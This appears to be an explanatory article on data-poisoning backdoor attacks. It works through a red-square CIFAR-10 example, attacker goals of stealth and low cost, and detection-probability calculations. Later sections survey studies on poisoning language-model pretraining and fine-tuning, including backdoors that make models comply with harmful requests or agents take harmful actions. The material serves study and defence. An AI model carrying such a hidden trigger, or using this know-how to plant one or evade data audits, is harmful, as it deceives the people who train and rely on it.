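# Poisonless and costless goals in backdoor attacks: why attackers want poisoned samples hidden and cheap

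## How altered training data plants a backdoor

In a backdoor attack by data poisoning, an attacker slips a few altered samples into a training set that somebody else uses to train a machine-learning model. The trained model works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. This planted behaviour is the backdoor. Attackers also want the altered samples to stay hidden and cost little, but neither helps them much unless the backdoor works.

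NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Early poisoning attacks made the whole model worse, which its owner can usually notice by monitoring accuracy. That monitoring doesn't reveal a backdoor, because a backdoor barely changes accuracy on ordinary inputs. NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who in *BadNets* built a traffic-sign detector that read stop signs with a small yellow square on them as speed-limit signs.

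### How a model learns from labelled examples

The training set of CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark in this field, has 50,000 small photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes such as dog, horse and truck. Each photograph has a label that names its class. A classifier is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in a photograph's pixels and computes a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction. Training uses a loss, a number that grows as the predictions and labels disagree more. An optimisation procedure adjusts the parameters a little to lower the average loss, and repeats this over the whole set many times.

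The loss depends only on how well the model's predictions match the labels, not on which features the model uses to make them. If a watermark in the corner of the image reliably accompanies the label "dog", the model will tend to learn to use it, just as it would with a dog's ears.

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues planted a backdoor in models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in the training set and left the labels unchanged. The trained models then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. They also found that adding a tennis ball to a test image could make a model answer "tennis ball" without any poisoning, because of what the ordinary training pictures of that class looked like. They concluded that, without assumptions about the data or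 the attack, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature.

### The attack in order

Suppose the attacker wants every photograph with a small red square in it to come out as "dog".

1. The attacker chooses samples: 500 of the 45,000 photographs that do not show dogs. Most published attacks pick at random.
2. The attacker adds the trigger, here by pasting the red square onto each of the 500. Other attacks blend a faint image over the whole picture, or vary the trigger from one sample to the next.
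3. The attacker sets the label of all 500 to "dog", whatever they show.
4. The attacker puts the altered photographs back in place of the originals and releases the data. The set still holds 50,000 photographs, 49,500 of them untouched. In one scenario from *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and the victim downloads it.
5. The victim trains a model, with an architecture and settings of the victim's own choosing. The attacker can only wait.
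6. Once the model is in use, the attacker presents the trigger, by submitting a photograph of a horse, say, with the red square on it. The model answers "dog".

According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and test data. An attacker who can poison a dataset but can't get an input to the finished model therefore gains very little.

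### What the poisoned samples do during training

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, write the victim's loss as a sum with a clean part and a poisoned part. For the running example it is:

L = (1/50,000) × [ Σ ℓ(f(x), y) over the 49,500 clean photographs + Σ ℓ(f(x′), "dog") over the 500 poisoned ones ]

Here f is the model, ℓ is the loss on a single photograph, y is the correct label and x′ is a photograph with the square added. A model that ignores the square gets nearly all of the 500 wrong, since their other features are those of horses and trucks. Detecting the red square lets the model fit all 500 at once, though it could in principle memorise them one at a time instead. Detecting the square also barely raises the first sum, because hardly any clean photograph contains one.

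Gu and colleagues found such detectors inside two backdoored networks. In their handwritten-digit network, some first-layer filters had specialised in the trigger. Their traffic-sign network had no such filters in its early layers, but groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer fired only when the trigger was present.

In an experiment almost identical to the running example, Khaddaj and colleagues planted a small red square in a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images to a single class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the altered dataset, so the number of poisoned images varied from model to model. Models trained on more poisoned images favoured the planted label more strongly on other images with the square. Their output on clean images did not change with the number of poisoned images.

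*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) solves a small version of the problem exactly. The model is a single neuron, f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c, which sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of f. Only the squared term can act as a trigger detector. In that term, u is a direction in input space, and β sets how strongly the neuron responds to inputs far along that direction. The attacker takes a fraction π of one class, shifts those inputs by a trigger of strength α, and flips their labels.

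With no poison, the best fit sets β, the coefficient of the squared term, to 0, and the neuron is an ordinary linear classifier. With poison, β becomes nonzero. If the trigger is unrelated to the real difference between the classes and the poisoned fraction π is small, β grows in proportion to πα². A triggered input lies about α along the trigger direction, so squaring adds another factor of α². The detector's push towards the target class therefore scales as πα⁴, compared with πα² for a purely linear model. Clean accuracy changes only on the order of π².

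With these exponents, an attacker who cuts the poisoned fraction by a factor of 100 needs a trigger ten times as strong to fool the linear model as often, but only about three times as strong to fool the model with a detector. On data fitted to handwritten 3s and 8s, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger strength, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the detector and 15% without it. The model is much simpler than a real network, and the analysis assumes that the neuron already has the best possible direction u. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum, so this assumption does not seem too generous.

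### Measuring whether it worked

One of the two numbers researchers report for the trained model is clean accuracy, the share of test inputs without the trigger that it classifies correctly. This number is informative only when compared with the clean accuracy of the same model trained on unpoisoned data. In Gu and colleagues' digit experiments, backdoors that made the model misclassify one chosen digit as another raised the error rate on clean images by at most 0.17 percentage points.

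The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose the victim has 10,000 test photographs, 1,000 per class. A tester excludes the dogs, which a correct model would label "dog" anyway, and adds the red square to the other 9,000. If the model labels 8,100 of those "dog", the ASR is 90%. That figure is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues measured an average ASR of 89% after poisoning 432 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, 48 from each non-target class, with a small patch as the trigger.

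Some papers instead report accuracy on triggered images, where lower accuracy means a more successful attack. With ten equally sized classes, a fully successful attack still leaves accuracy at about 10%, because a model that labels every triggered image as a dog is correct on the images that do show dogs.

Two further numbers describe the poison set, meaning all the samples that the attacker adds or alters. They are its size and the poisoning rate, which is that size divided by the size of the training set. Poisoning 500 images gives a rate of 1% in a training set of 50,000 but only 0.01% in a set of five million, although the attacker does the same amount of work. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack CIFAR-10 at a rate of 0.04%, or 20 images.

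Different papers may calculate poisoning rates with different denominators. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports each rate twice, once as a share of the whole training set and once as a share of the target class. If all 500 poisoned photographs in the running example belonged to the dog class, they would make up 1% of the training set and 10% of that class.

### Wrong labels and correct labels

The attack described so far is called dirty-label because the poisoned samples carry wrong labels. A person who looked at a photograph of a horse labeled "dog" could spot the error. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned samples keep their correct labels. The attacker would add the trigger to 500 photographs of actual dogs and leave their labels unchanged.

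Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because a dog with a red square already looks like a dog, so the model can reach a low loss on it without learning anything about the square. Many of these attacks therefore alter the image further to make its natural features less useful.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested dirty-label and clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. At a poisoning rate of 1.5%, two dirty-label attacks cut accuracy on triggered images to 20% and 50%, while a clean-label attack cut it only to 76%. At 5%, the dirty-label attacks cut it to 13% and 11%, and the clean-label attack to 42%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 86% to 87%. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a defence paper, had to poison half of the target class for its two clean-label attacks to work properly. With a tenth of the class poisoned, their ASRs were 48% and under 2%. Half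 the class would be 2,500 photographs in the running example.

Attackers often don't control the labels in the training data because someone else assigns them. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures or other outside methods determine each file's label.

### What the attacker controls

In *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who outsources training to a dishonest cloud provider, who may alter the data, change the training settings or edit the parameters by hand. In some runs, they adjusted the settings to get the training to converge. The customer's only safeguard was to test the returned model on held-out data, and a backdoored model passes that test.

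*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017), published the same year, assumes an attacker with almost none of that power. The attacker knows neither the model nor the victim's training data and can only add a few samples, for instance as an insider on the team that collects the data. About 50 poisoned samples among some 600,000, or less than 0.01%, were enough for an ASR above 90% on a face-recognition system.

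From here on, the attacker controls some of the training data but not the training process or the model. This data-only threat model is now the usual one in poisoning research. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences, separates these attacks from those in which the attacker also controls the training. Confusingly, it and most other papers now class "BadNets" as data poisoning. In current papers, the name usually means adding a small patch and changing the label, which doesn't require control of the training.

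The attacker's knowledge varies between papers. In *Diversity Matters*, the attacker can look through the full training set but knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training procedure. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with neither access to the training set nor knowledge of the model. The defender in *SCR* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, can inspect all the data, controls the training and has a small set of samples known to be clean, but does not know whether any data is poisoned, or the trigger, poisoning rate or target class.

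### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

In the running example, the victim trains the model from scratch, so its parameters start at random values and everything it learns comes from the one dataset. Training is now often split into stages. Pretraining fits a model to a very large, general dataset, often from the web, and fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Large language models usually also go through preference alignment, which trains them using judgments about which answers are better or worse. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts each of these stages as a possible point of attack. In a language model, the trigger can be a phrase, and the text that the model is trained to produce takes the place of the label.

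Five hundred poisoned samples make up a tenth of a fine-tuning set of 5,000, but only a tiny fraction of a pretraining set with billions of documents. A backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive later training, which may use data the attacker never altered.

Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for US traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish ones. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. In a network that had never been backdoored, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points. The backdoor had survived retraining, but it was much weaker than on US signs, where the same kind of attack had reduced accuracy to 1.3%.

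## What the two goals mean

Poisoned photographs can't plant a backdoor if somebody finds and deletes them before training starts. The backdoor may also not be worth planting if that costs the attacker more than the backdoor will earn.

The attacker's poisonless goal is to hide the poison set from anyone or anything that inspects the training data. A person might look through the photographs, or a program might compute statistics on them. A defender who finds poisoned samples can delete them or discard the whole dataset. Discarding the dataset always defeats the attack, but deleting three poisoned photographs out of 500 probably doesn't.

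The costless goal is to choose, make, revise and place the poison set with little computing, money, knowledge or access. Both goals are matters of degree, because every attack takes some resources and whether a poison set escapes notice depends on how hard someone looks.

Neither "poisonless" nor "costless" is a standard term. Most papers refer instead to stealth, efficiency or a small budget. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023) come close to "costless" in *A Proxy-Free Strategy for Practically Improving the Poisoning Efficiency in Backdoor Attacks*, where they aim to make poisoning more efficient "without incurring additional costs". They measure cost as computing time, which they save by choosing samples without first training a trial backdoor.

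### Stealth and efficiency in the literature

Papers define "stealthiness" differently. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) defines it as a concealed trigger together with a small poisoning rate. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* (2024), a paper on speech recognition, defines it as escaping human examination and machine detection. It counts a low poisoning rate as part of effectiveness, but adds that a high proportion of poisoned samples may make an attack less stealthy. A "stealthier" attack may therefore have a fainter trigger or fewer poisoned samples.

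Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found the same confusion when they reviewed 65 papers. They separate four properties that researchers have called stealth:

- clean labels on the poisoned samples
- efficiency, the relationship between the amount of data the attacker poisons and the results of the attack
- input stealthiness, how well the poisoned data avoids detection
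- model stealthiness, how well the trained model avoids detection

Input stealthiness is the closest of these to the poisonless goal, but its formula averages a naturalness score over triggered test inputs, while the poisonless goal concerns the training samples. An average may also be the wrong summary. If 49 of 50 poisoned samples look perfectly natural and one looks absurd, the average score is 0.98, but the absurd one could still prompt an investigation.

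Costs get less attention. Of the six kinds of metric in Fendley and colleagues' framework, only efficiency has much to do with cost, and it is measured in samples. The framework has no metric for computing, money or access. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) does treat these as costs, and argues that earlier methods for choosing samples are expensive and sometimes impractical because they require training and assume access to the entire labelled training set. It instead studies an attacker who supplies data only for the target class.

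### The attacker's problem as an optimisation

The two goals fit into a single optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a poison set S and a method m for finding and placing it, so as to

minimise C_samples(S) + C_selection(m) + C_access(m)

subject to

ASR(S) ≥ a

A₀ − A(S) ≤ ε

P_detect(S) ≤ δ

C_samples is the cost of making the poisoned samples. C_selection is the cost of choosing which samples to poison and revising that choice, including the cost of any models the attacker trains along the way. C_access is the cost of learning about the victim and getting the poisoned samples into the training set.

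In the constraints, A₀ is the clean accuracy of a model trained on unpoisoned data, A(S) is the clean accuracy of a model trained on the poisoned data, and P_detect(S) is the probability that inspection reveals the poison set. The attacker picks the thresholds a, ε and δ. For the red-square attack on CIFAR-10, these might be an ASR of at least 90%, a clean accuracy loss of at most one percentage point, and a detection probability of at most 5%.

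The attacker's costless goal is to minimise a sum, and the poisonless goal is to meet a constraint on detection. The number of poisoned samples affects both.

Adding up the resources an attack uses requires a common unit, and the exchange rate between samples and computing varies a lot between attackers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier selection method that matched the ASR of random selection with 47% to 75% as many samples, and they timed that method at 9,150 seconds on one graphics processor. An attacker who would otherwise poison 500 photographs could save between 125 and 265 of them. Considering resources alone, the search is worthwhile only if avoiding one photograph is worth more than roughly 35 to 73 seconds of processor time. It probably is for an attacker who has to smuggle photographs in one at a time, but it might not be for one who publishes a whole poisoned dataset and can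 add more with almost no effort.

Published formulations usually cover only part of this problem. Seddik and Seddik fix the poisoned fraction and look for the weakest trigger that reaches a target ASR, and they call the result the budget curve. Their attacker's "cost" is the pair of poisoned fraction and trigger strength. It is closer to a risk of detection than to an expense, because the fraction affects how well the attack evades statistical detection and the strength affects how visible the trigger is.

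Their analysis also shows that the problem may have no solution, because when the poisoned fraction is very small, the ASR in their model levels off below 100% however strong the trigger gets. The ceiling depends on how far apart the two classes are, but under their formula it is never below about 97.7%, so it would matter only to an attacker who needs a higher ASR than that.

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) fix the number of poisoned samples and the number of trial runs, then maximise the attack success rate (ASR). Each trial run fine-tunes a model on a candidate poison set and measures how well the backdoor works. Maximising the ASR within a budget explores the same trade-off as minimising the budget needed to reach a given ASR.

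Their results show why selection needs its own term in the sum. They attacked an eight-billion-parameter language model in three settings, keeping the trigger, the clean data and the number of poisoned samples fixed within each. Held-out ASR ranged from 3% to 80% depending on the poison set. Finding the best set by brute force is infeasible, since there are about 10²¹ ways to pick 9 samples from 900 candidates and an attacker may be able to run only a few hundred trials.

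Muhamed and colleagues' stated problem has no detection constraint, so its solution could be a set that any reviewer would spot.

Attackers can't check any of the three constraints directly. The ASR and clean accuracy depend on a model the victim hasn't trained yet, and the chance of detection depends on an inspection the attacker may know nothing about. The attacker can estimate the first two with trial runs, but these add to the computation needed to select samples. To estimate the chance of detection, the attacker has to guess what the defender will do.

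### Two early lists of goals

Chen and colleagues listed six goals for their 2017 attack on face recognition. The attack should work under the two restrictions already described, that the attacker knows neither the model nor the training data. It should also be targeted, need few poisoned samples, use a trigger that is hard to notice, and work with physical objects such as a pair of glasses.

They wanted few poisoned samples ("limited injection volume") partly for stealth, which serves the poisonless goal, and partly for practicality, which serves the costless goal. Earlier work had mostly assumed that the attacker could poison a large share of the training set, for example 20%. With only 5 to 50 samples, the attacker needs to compromise just one member of the team that collects the data.

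A hard-to-notice trigger mainly serves the poisonless goal, because it lowers the chance that someone removes a poisoned sample. Another reason to use one, given by Chen and colleagues, is that it keeps other attackers from using the backdoor.

Two of the items assume that the attacker doesn't know the model or the training data. Chen and colleagues argued that an attack that needs neither is more realistic, because getting access to a company's model or training data can be very expensive.

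They also quantified success, giving an ASR above 90% and a clean accuracy above 95% as examples of high scores. None of their three evaluation metrics measures detection, but they printed examples of poisoned photographs and observed that the pattern was hard to see.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, came closer to the full optimisation. Their attack, StingRay, makes a model misclassify one particular input without using a trigger, so it is not a backdoor attack. But they sorted the attacker's constraints into success, defence and budget, which also apply well to backdoors.

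One formulation requires poisoned samples to be "individually inconspicuous" and "collectively inconspicuous". Individually inconspicuous samples closely resemble ordinary training samples, which is part of the poisonless goal. "Collectively inconspicuous" means that the samples together must not do much damage to the model's overall performance, so it describes their effect on the model rather than the poison set itself, and corresponds to the limit on lost clean accuracy.

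Suciu and colleagues measured this damage with the performance drop ratio, the poisoned model's performance divided by the clean model's. A fixed threshold on this ratio allows a more accurate classifier a larger drop. At 0.99, a classifier that scores 98% may lose almost a percentage point, while one that scores 40% may lose only 0.4 points. Suciu and colleagues wrote that the ratio reflects the opposite, that a smaller drop is enough to raise suspicion when the classifier is more accurate. A limit on the absolute loss, such as ε, at least allows both classifiers the same drop.

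Their treatment of cost is more concrete than Chen and colleagues'. One of their four targets was a system that predicts from Twitter posts which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. As an example of why placing samples can be expensive, they noted that an attacker might have to run a network of bots to feed this system fake tweets.

An attacker may also have to make noticeably more samples than the attack needs, because some turn out to be unusable. For an attack on a detector of malicious Android apps, Suciu and colleagues tried to craft 25,482 harmless-looking apps, but 5,850 attempts did not produce valid files. Antivirus products flagged as malicious 11% of 11,847 samples built from apps still considered benign, which would have given those samples the wrong label for the attacker's purpose.

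StingRay sets both a minimum and a maximum number of poisoned samples. The minimum allows for a defence that filters some of them out. The maximum is there because a larger share of poisoned data might raise suspicion, or because the attacker might run out of budget. More money would help only with the second problem.

### What the poisonless goal leaves out

An attack that uses no poison does not meet the poisonless goal in this sense, despite the name. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin plant a backdoor by editing a model's parameters directly. Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing because the data isn't poisoned. But the attacker needs access to the model, which the data-only threat model rules out.

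The poisonless goal also doesn't require a trigger that nobody notices when the attacker finally uses it. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the difference with a pair of purple sunglasses. In the poisoned training photographs, they blended the sunglasses into each face at 20% strength, so every affected pixel was

0.2 × (sunglasses) + 0.8 × (original photograph).

At test time, the attack used the trigger at full strength, equivalent to wearing the sunglasses. With 57 poisoned samples, the attack success rate was above 90%. Anyone near the camera could have seen the sunglasses, but they appeared in the training data only as a faint tint around the eyes, which a reviewer would have had to spot.

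Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants the model to misbehave on certain ordinary inputs may alter training samples and leave the test input alone. There is then no trigger to notice at test time, but the altered training samples might still be obvious.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) distinguishes defenders who can examine the training data from those who receive only a trained model. Even poisoned samples that look entirely natural may leave traces in the model, such as the groups of neurons that Gu and colleagues found firing only when a trigger was present. An attacker who worries about this must also limit the chance that inspecting the model reveals the backdoor. The limit on lost clean accuracy helps only a little, because it protects only against an owner who checks accuracy on ordinary inputs.

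The boundary between inspecting data and inspecting a model is not always clear. For example, the spectral signatures technique looks for an unusually strong common direction in a model's internal representations of the data. Fendley and colleagues discuss it under model stealthiness, while *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* lists it among the ways to find and remove poisoned training data. The technique needs a trained model, but it finds poisoned samples, so an attacker pursuing the poisonless goal has to evade it.

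### Hard cases

The definitions give fairly clear answers for most attacks. A few are more awkward, and a rough formula for the chance of detection helps with them. Suppose that a reviewer looks at a random fraction f of the training set and recognises each poisoned sample they see with probability q. With n poisoned samples, and treating each as independent, the chance of finding at least one is

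P_detect ≈ 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ.

#### Five blatantly mislabelled samples

Chen and colleagues' smallest attack used five samples in a training set of around 600,000. The attacker photographs their own face, adds a little random noise to make five versions, and labels all of them as somebody else, such as an employee with access to most of the building. Anyone who knew both people would see the error immediately, so q is close to 1.

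A random check of 1% of the photographs would miss all five about 95% of the time. A check of 10% would catch at least one about 41% of the time, and a full check would catch them all. The same five photographs would therefore meet a 5% limit on the chance of detection under the 1% check but not under the 10% check, so "poisonless" means little unless the inspection is specified.

A sensible reviewer might not choose photographs at random. The dataset covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 photographs each. A reviewer who checked only the photographs of employees with high-level access would be much more likely to find all five poisoned photographs, with a small fraction of the work.

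#### Thousands of natural-looking samples

A poison set can instead contain thousands of samples with correct labels and barely visible changes. *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) explains that keeping the labels correct means poisoning more samples. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff in models that predict numbers. Attacks that use as few points as possible tend to need unusual ones, which are easy to detect. Making each point harder to detect weakens its effect, so the attacker needs more of them.

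Suppose the attacker poisons 2,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. A reviewer who checks 1% of the dataset will see about 25 of them. To keep the chance of detection below 5%, the reviewer must have no more than about a 0.2% chance of recognising each one. The real limit is probably lower, because a reviewer who sees the same odd feature 25 times is likely to become suspicious. A program that compares thousands of samples might also find a pattern that isn't noticeable in any single photograph.

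If the changes are subtle enough, the poison set meets the poisonless goal. Whether it meets the costless goal depends mostly on how hard it is to get the samples into the dataset. A simple script can alter 2,500 photographs about as easily as 25. An attacker who publishes the entire dataset can include all 2,500 with almost no extra effort, but an attacker who can contribute only a hundred photographs can't carry out the attack.

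#### A cheap poison set that needs an insider

Making five noisy copies of a photograph takes no special computing and no knowledge of the victim's model, but Chen and colleagues' attacker still needs someone on the data-collection team to add them to the dataset. The attack looks almost costless if we count only the number of samples or the computing time. It may be expensive under the full definition, because bribing or impersonating an employee costs money and the attacker could get caught.

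This cost depends little on the number of samples. An insider needs about the same access to place 5 samples as to place 50, so a selection method that needs fewer samples would save the attacker very little, though it might make the samples harder to find. The cost also depends on the attacker, since an employee with a grudge may already have all the access the attack requires.

Another of Suciu and colleagues' targets, a system that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach, is a more extreme case. The attacker can't add any samples to the training set, because each one is a real organisation. To make even small changes to the data, the attacker would have to compromise the blacklists that record malicious activity, or break into some of the organisations and misuse their servers.

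Comparisons between selection methods usually leave out this kind of cost. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker can already poison part of the training data. This assumption is reasonable for comparing two ways of choosing samples, since both need the same access, but it means their "additional costs" exclude what could be the largest expense of a real attack.

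## Why fewer poisoned samples serve both goals, and how few are enough

An attacker whose main expense is bribing an insider saves little by poisoning 5 samples instead of 50. Most papers nevertheless treat a smaller poison set as better for the attacker in every way. The usual argument goes like this:

1. Every poisoned sample costs something to make and place.
2. Every poisoned sample gives an inspector another chance to discover the attack.
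3. So the attacker wants the smallest poison set that still plants the backdoor.

*CIS-BA* (2025), an attack on systems that locate objects in video, notes that a high poisoning rate may hurt the model's ordinary performance and alert its user, while a low rate may not plant a reliable backdoor. In its tests, the ASR levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%.

The cost in the first premise can be tiny. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey, cites an estimate of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. That is 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each, so using half as many would save an attacker $30. The saving is larger for an attacker who has to sneak in samples one at a time.

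The second premise depends on who the attacker is. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that outside attackers keep to low poisoning rates, typically 5% or less, to avoid alerting the company that builds the model. A malicious builder has nobody to hide the training data from and could poison all of it. The premise holds under the data-only threat model, but the risk added by each extra sample varies a lot.

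### The chance that an audit finds poison

Suppose a reviewer draws n items at random from a training set with poisoning rate r, and recognises every poisoned item that comes up. Each draw misses the poison with probability 1 − r, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one poisoned item is

P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Here n is the number of audited items, not the number of poisoned samples as in the earlier formula for a reviewer who checks a fixed fraction of the data. This formula treats the draws as independent, which is accurate enough when the audit covers a small part of the dataset.

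For an audit of 300 items and a poisoning rate of 1%, P is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. At a rate of 0.1%, it is about 26%, so removing nine tenths of the poison cuts the risk by less than a factor of four. This is because at 1% the reviewer sees three poisoned items on average but needs only one, so much of the extra poison adds little to the risk. When n × r is well below 1, P is close to n × r, and halving the poison set roughly halves the risk.

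If an illustrative corpus of 100 million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the poisoning rate is 0.00025%. A team that reads 10,000 documents has about a 2.5% chance of finding any of the poisoned ones. For a 95% chance, the team would have to read about 1.2 million.

These figures overstate the reviewer's success because they count every poisoned item the reviewer sees as recognised. If the reviewer recognises only half of them, r becomes r/2, and the 95% in the first example falls to 78%.

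A larger dataset protects the attacker only if the audit doesn't grow with it. An audit that covers 1% of the documents finds at least one of 250 poisoned ones about 92% of the time, whether the corpus holds one million documents or 100 million. But 1% of the larger corpus is a million documents, and auditors are unlikely to read that many.

### Where image backdoors stop forming

In 2023, Zhu and colleagues measured how the ASR on CIFAR-10 falls as the poison set shrinks from 432 images to 27. The table gives their average ASR for a small patch trigger, with samples picked at random and by their own selection method. The last column applies the audit formula to 300 images, assuming the reviewer recognises every poisoned one.

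| Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | ASR, random samples | ASR, selected samples | Chance that the audit finds one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.054% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 54 | 0.108% | 1.7% | 5.7% | 28% |
| 108 | 0.216% | 63% | 76% | 48% |
| 216 | 0.432% | 82% | 86% | 73% |
| 432 | 0.864% | 89% | 92% | 93% |

The backdoor practically disappears when the number of poisoned images drops from 108 to 54. Better selection helps at 108 images but has no effect at 27. Zhu and colleagues concluded that with a fixed trigger, so few samples contain too little information to plant the backdoor, whichever ones the attacker picks.

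None of these sets would satisfy the attacker in the earlier example, who wanted an ASR of at least 90% and a detection probability of at most 5%. Against this audit, the 5% limit allows only eight recognisable images. To use 432, the attacker would need images so natural that a reviewer recognises at most about one in fifty of the poisoned images they see. The attacker therefore has to make the samples hard to spot as well as use fewer of them.

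The collapse is sharper for some attacks than for others. With a faint image blended over the whole picture, the ASR from random samples fell more gradually, from 89% at 432 images to 51% at 108 and 9% at 27. A trigger that varied from sample to sample reached 60% at 432 images and 2% at 108. A clean-label attack never exceeded 36% with random samples.

Attack success also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 99 of 50,000 images with the patch and got an ASR of 8%. Poisoning 108 images on CIFAR-10 had given 63%. The number of poisoned images and the poisoning rate were almost the same, so we can't predict success on a new task from either one.

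These experiments also can't show whether the number of poisoned samples or the poisoning rate matters more, because the dataset is fixed at 50,000 images and halving the number always halves the rate. Separating their effects requires changing the amount of clean data.

### A near-constant number of documents

Earlier work on poisoning the pretraining of language models assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, such as 0.1%. If so, larger models should be harder to attack, because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*.

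The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using training compute efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They tested each of these eight setups with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data. They ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 training runs.

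The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, because the text was noticeably degraded at that point.

With 250 documents, the attack succeeded at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100 documents. The threshold lies somewhere between the two, but no number in that range was tested. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest. The attack worked about equally well on both, even though the second share is more than 20 times as high.

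Model size and clean data grew together in the main comparison, so a larger model's faster learning might have offset the dilution. The runs with half and double the data help to rule this out, because the results were similar even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold at the same model size.

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5% and found that models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples had similar ASRs, regardless of the rate. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch, the group of samples used for a single parameter update, made each sample less effective. They suspect the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data.

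This may explain why clean data dilutes the poison so little. In one pass through a corpus, each poisoned document contributes to one update, however many clean documents surround it. The clean documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the trigger's learned effect.

In the single-neuron model of Seddik and Seddik, by contrast, the trigger detector grows in proportion to the poisoned fraction. Their analysis describes a model that has already reached the minimum of its average loss, which depends only on the proportions of clean and poisoned data. A single neuron also has to trade off fitting the clean data against fitting the poisoned data, while a large network can usually fit both.

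#### Fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 samples, with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned samples largely determined the ASR. A formula fitted to these runs implies that an attacker needs only three or four more poisoned samples when the dataset is 100 times larger, but Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

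The victim's training settings had a larger effect. One of these is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's parameters. When GPT-3.5-turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 samples, an ASR above 80% required 20 poisoned samples at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest. An outside attacker doesn't choose the learning rate and probably doesn't know it.

#### Harder behaviours and later training

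Two hundred and fifty poisoned documents are enough to plant one simple behaviour, but it may not last. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Fine-tuning on examples of the correct response, a simple stand-in for safety training, brought its attack success rate close to zero.

More complicated behaviours seem to need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent take a harmful action. They poisoned 0.1% of a corpus of 100 billion tokens, about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents contained. The backdoor survived clean fine-tuning and preference training. In a model with four billion parameters, the ASR was 93% with one kind of trigger and 11% with the other.

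Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, and the ASR rose with model size, from 13% at 0.6 billion parameters to 52% at 1.7 billion. The largest model's ASR stayed above zero at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than in the 250 documents. But an ASR above zero is easy to reach, particularly because they count a prompt as a success if any one of 32 attempts works.

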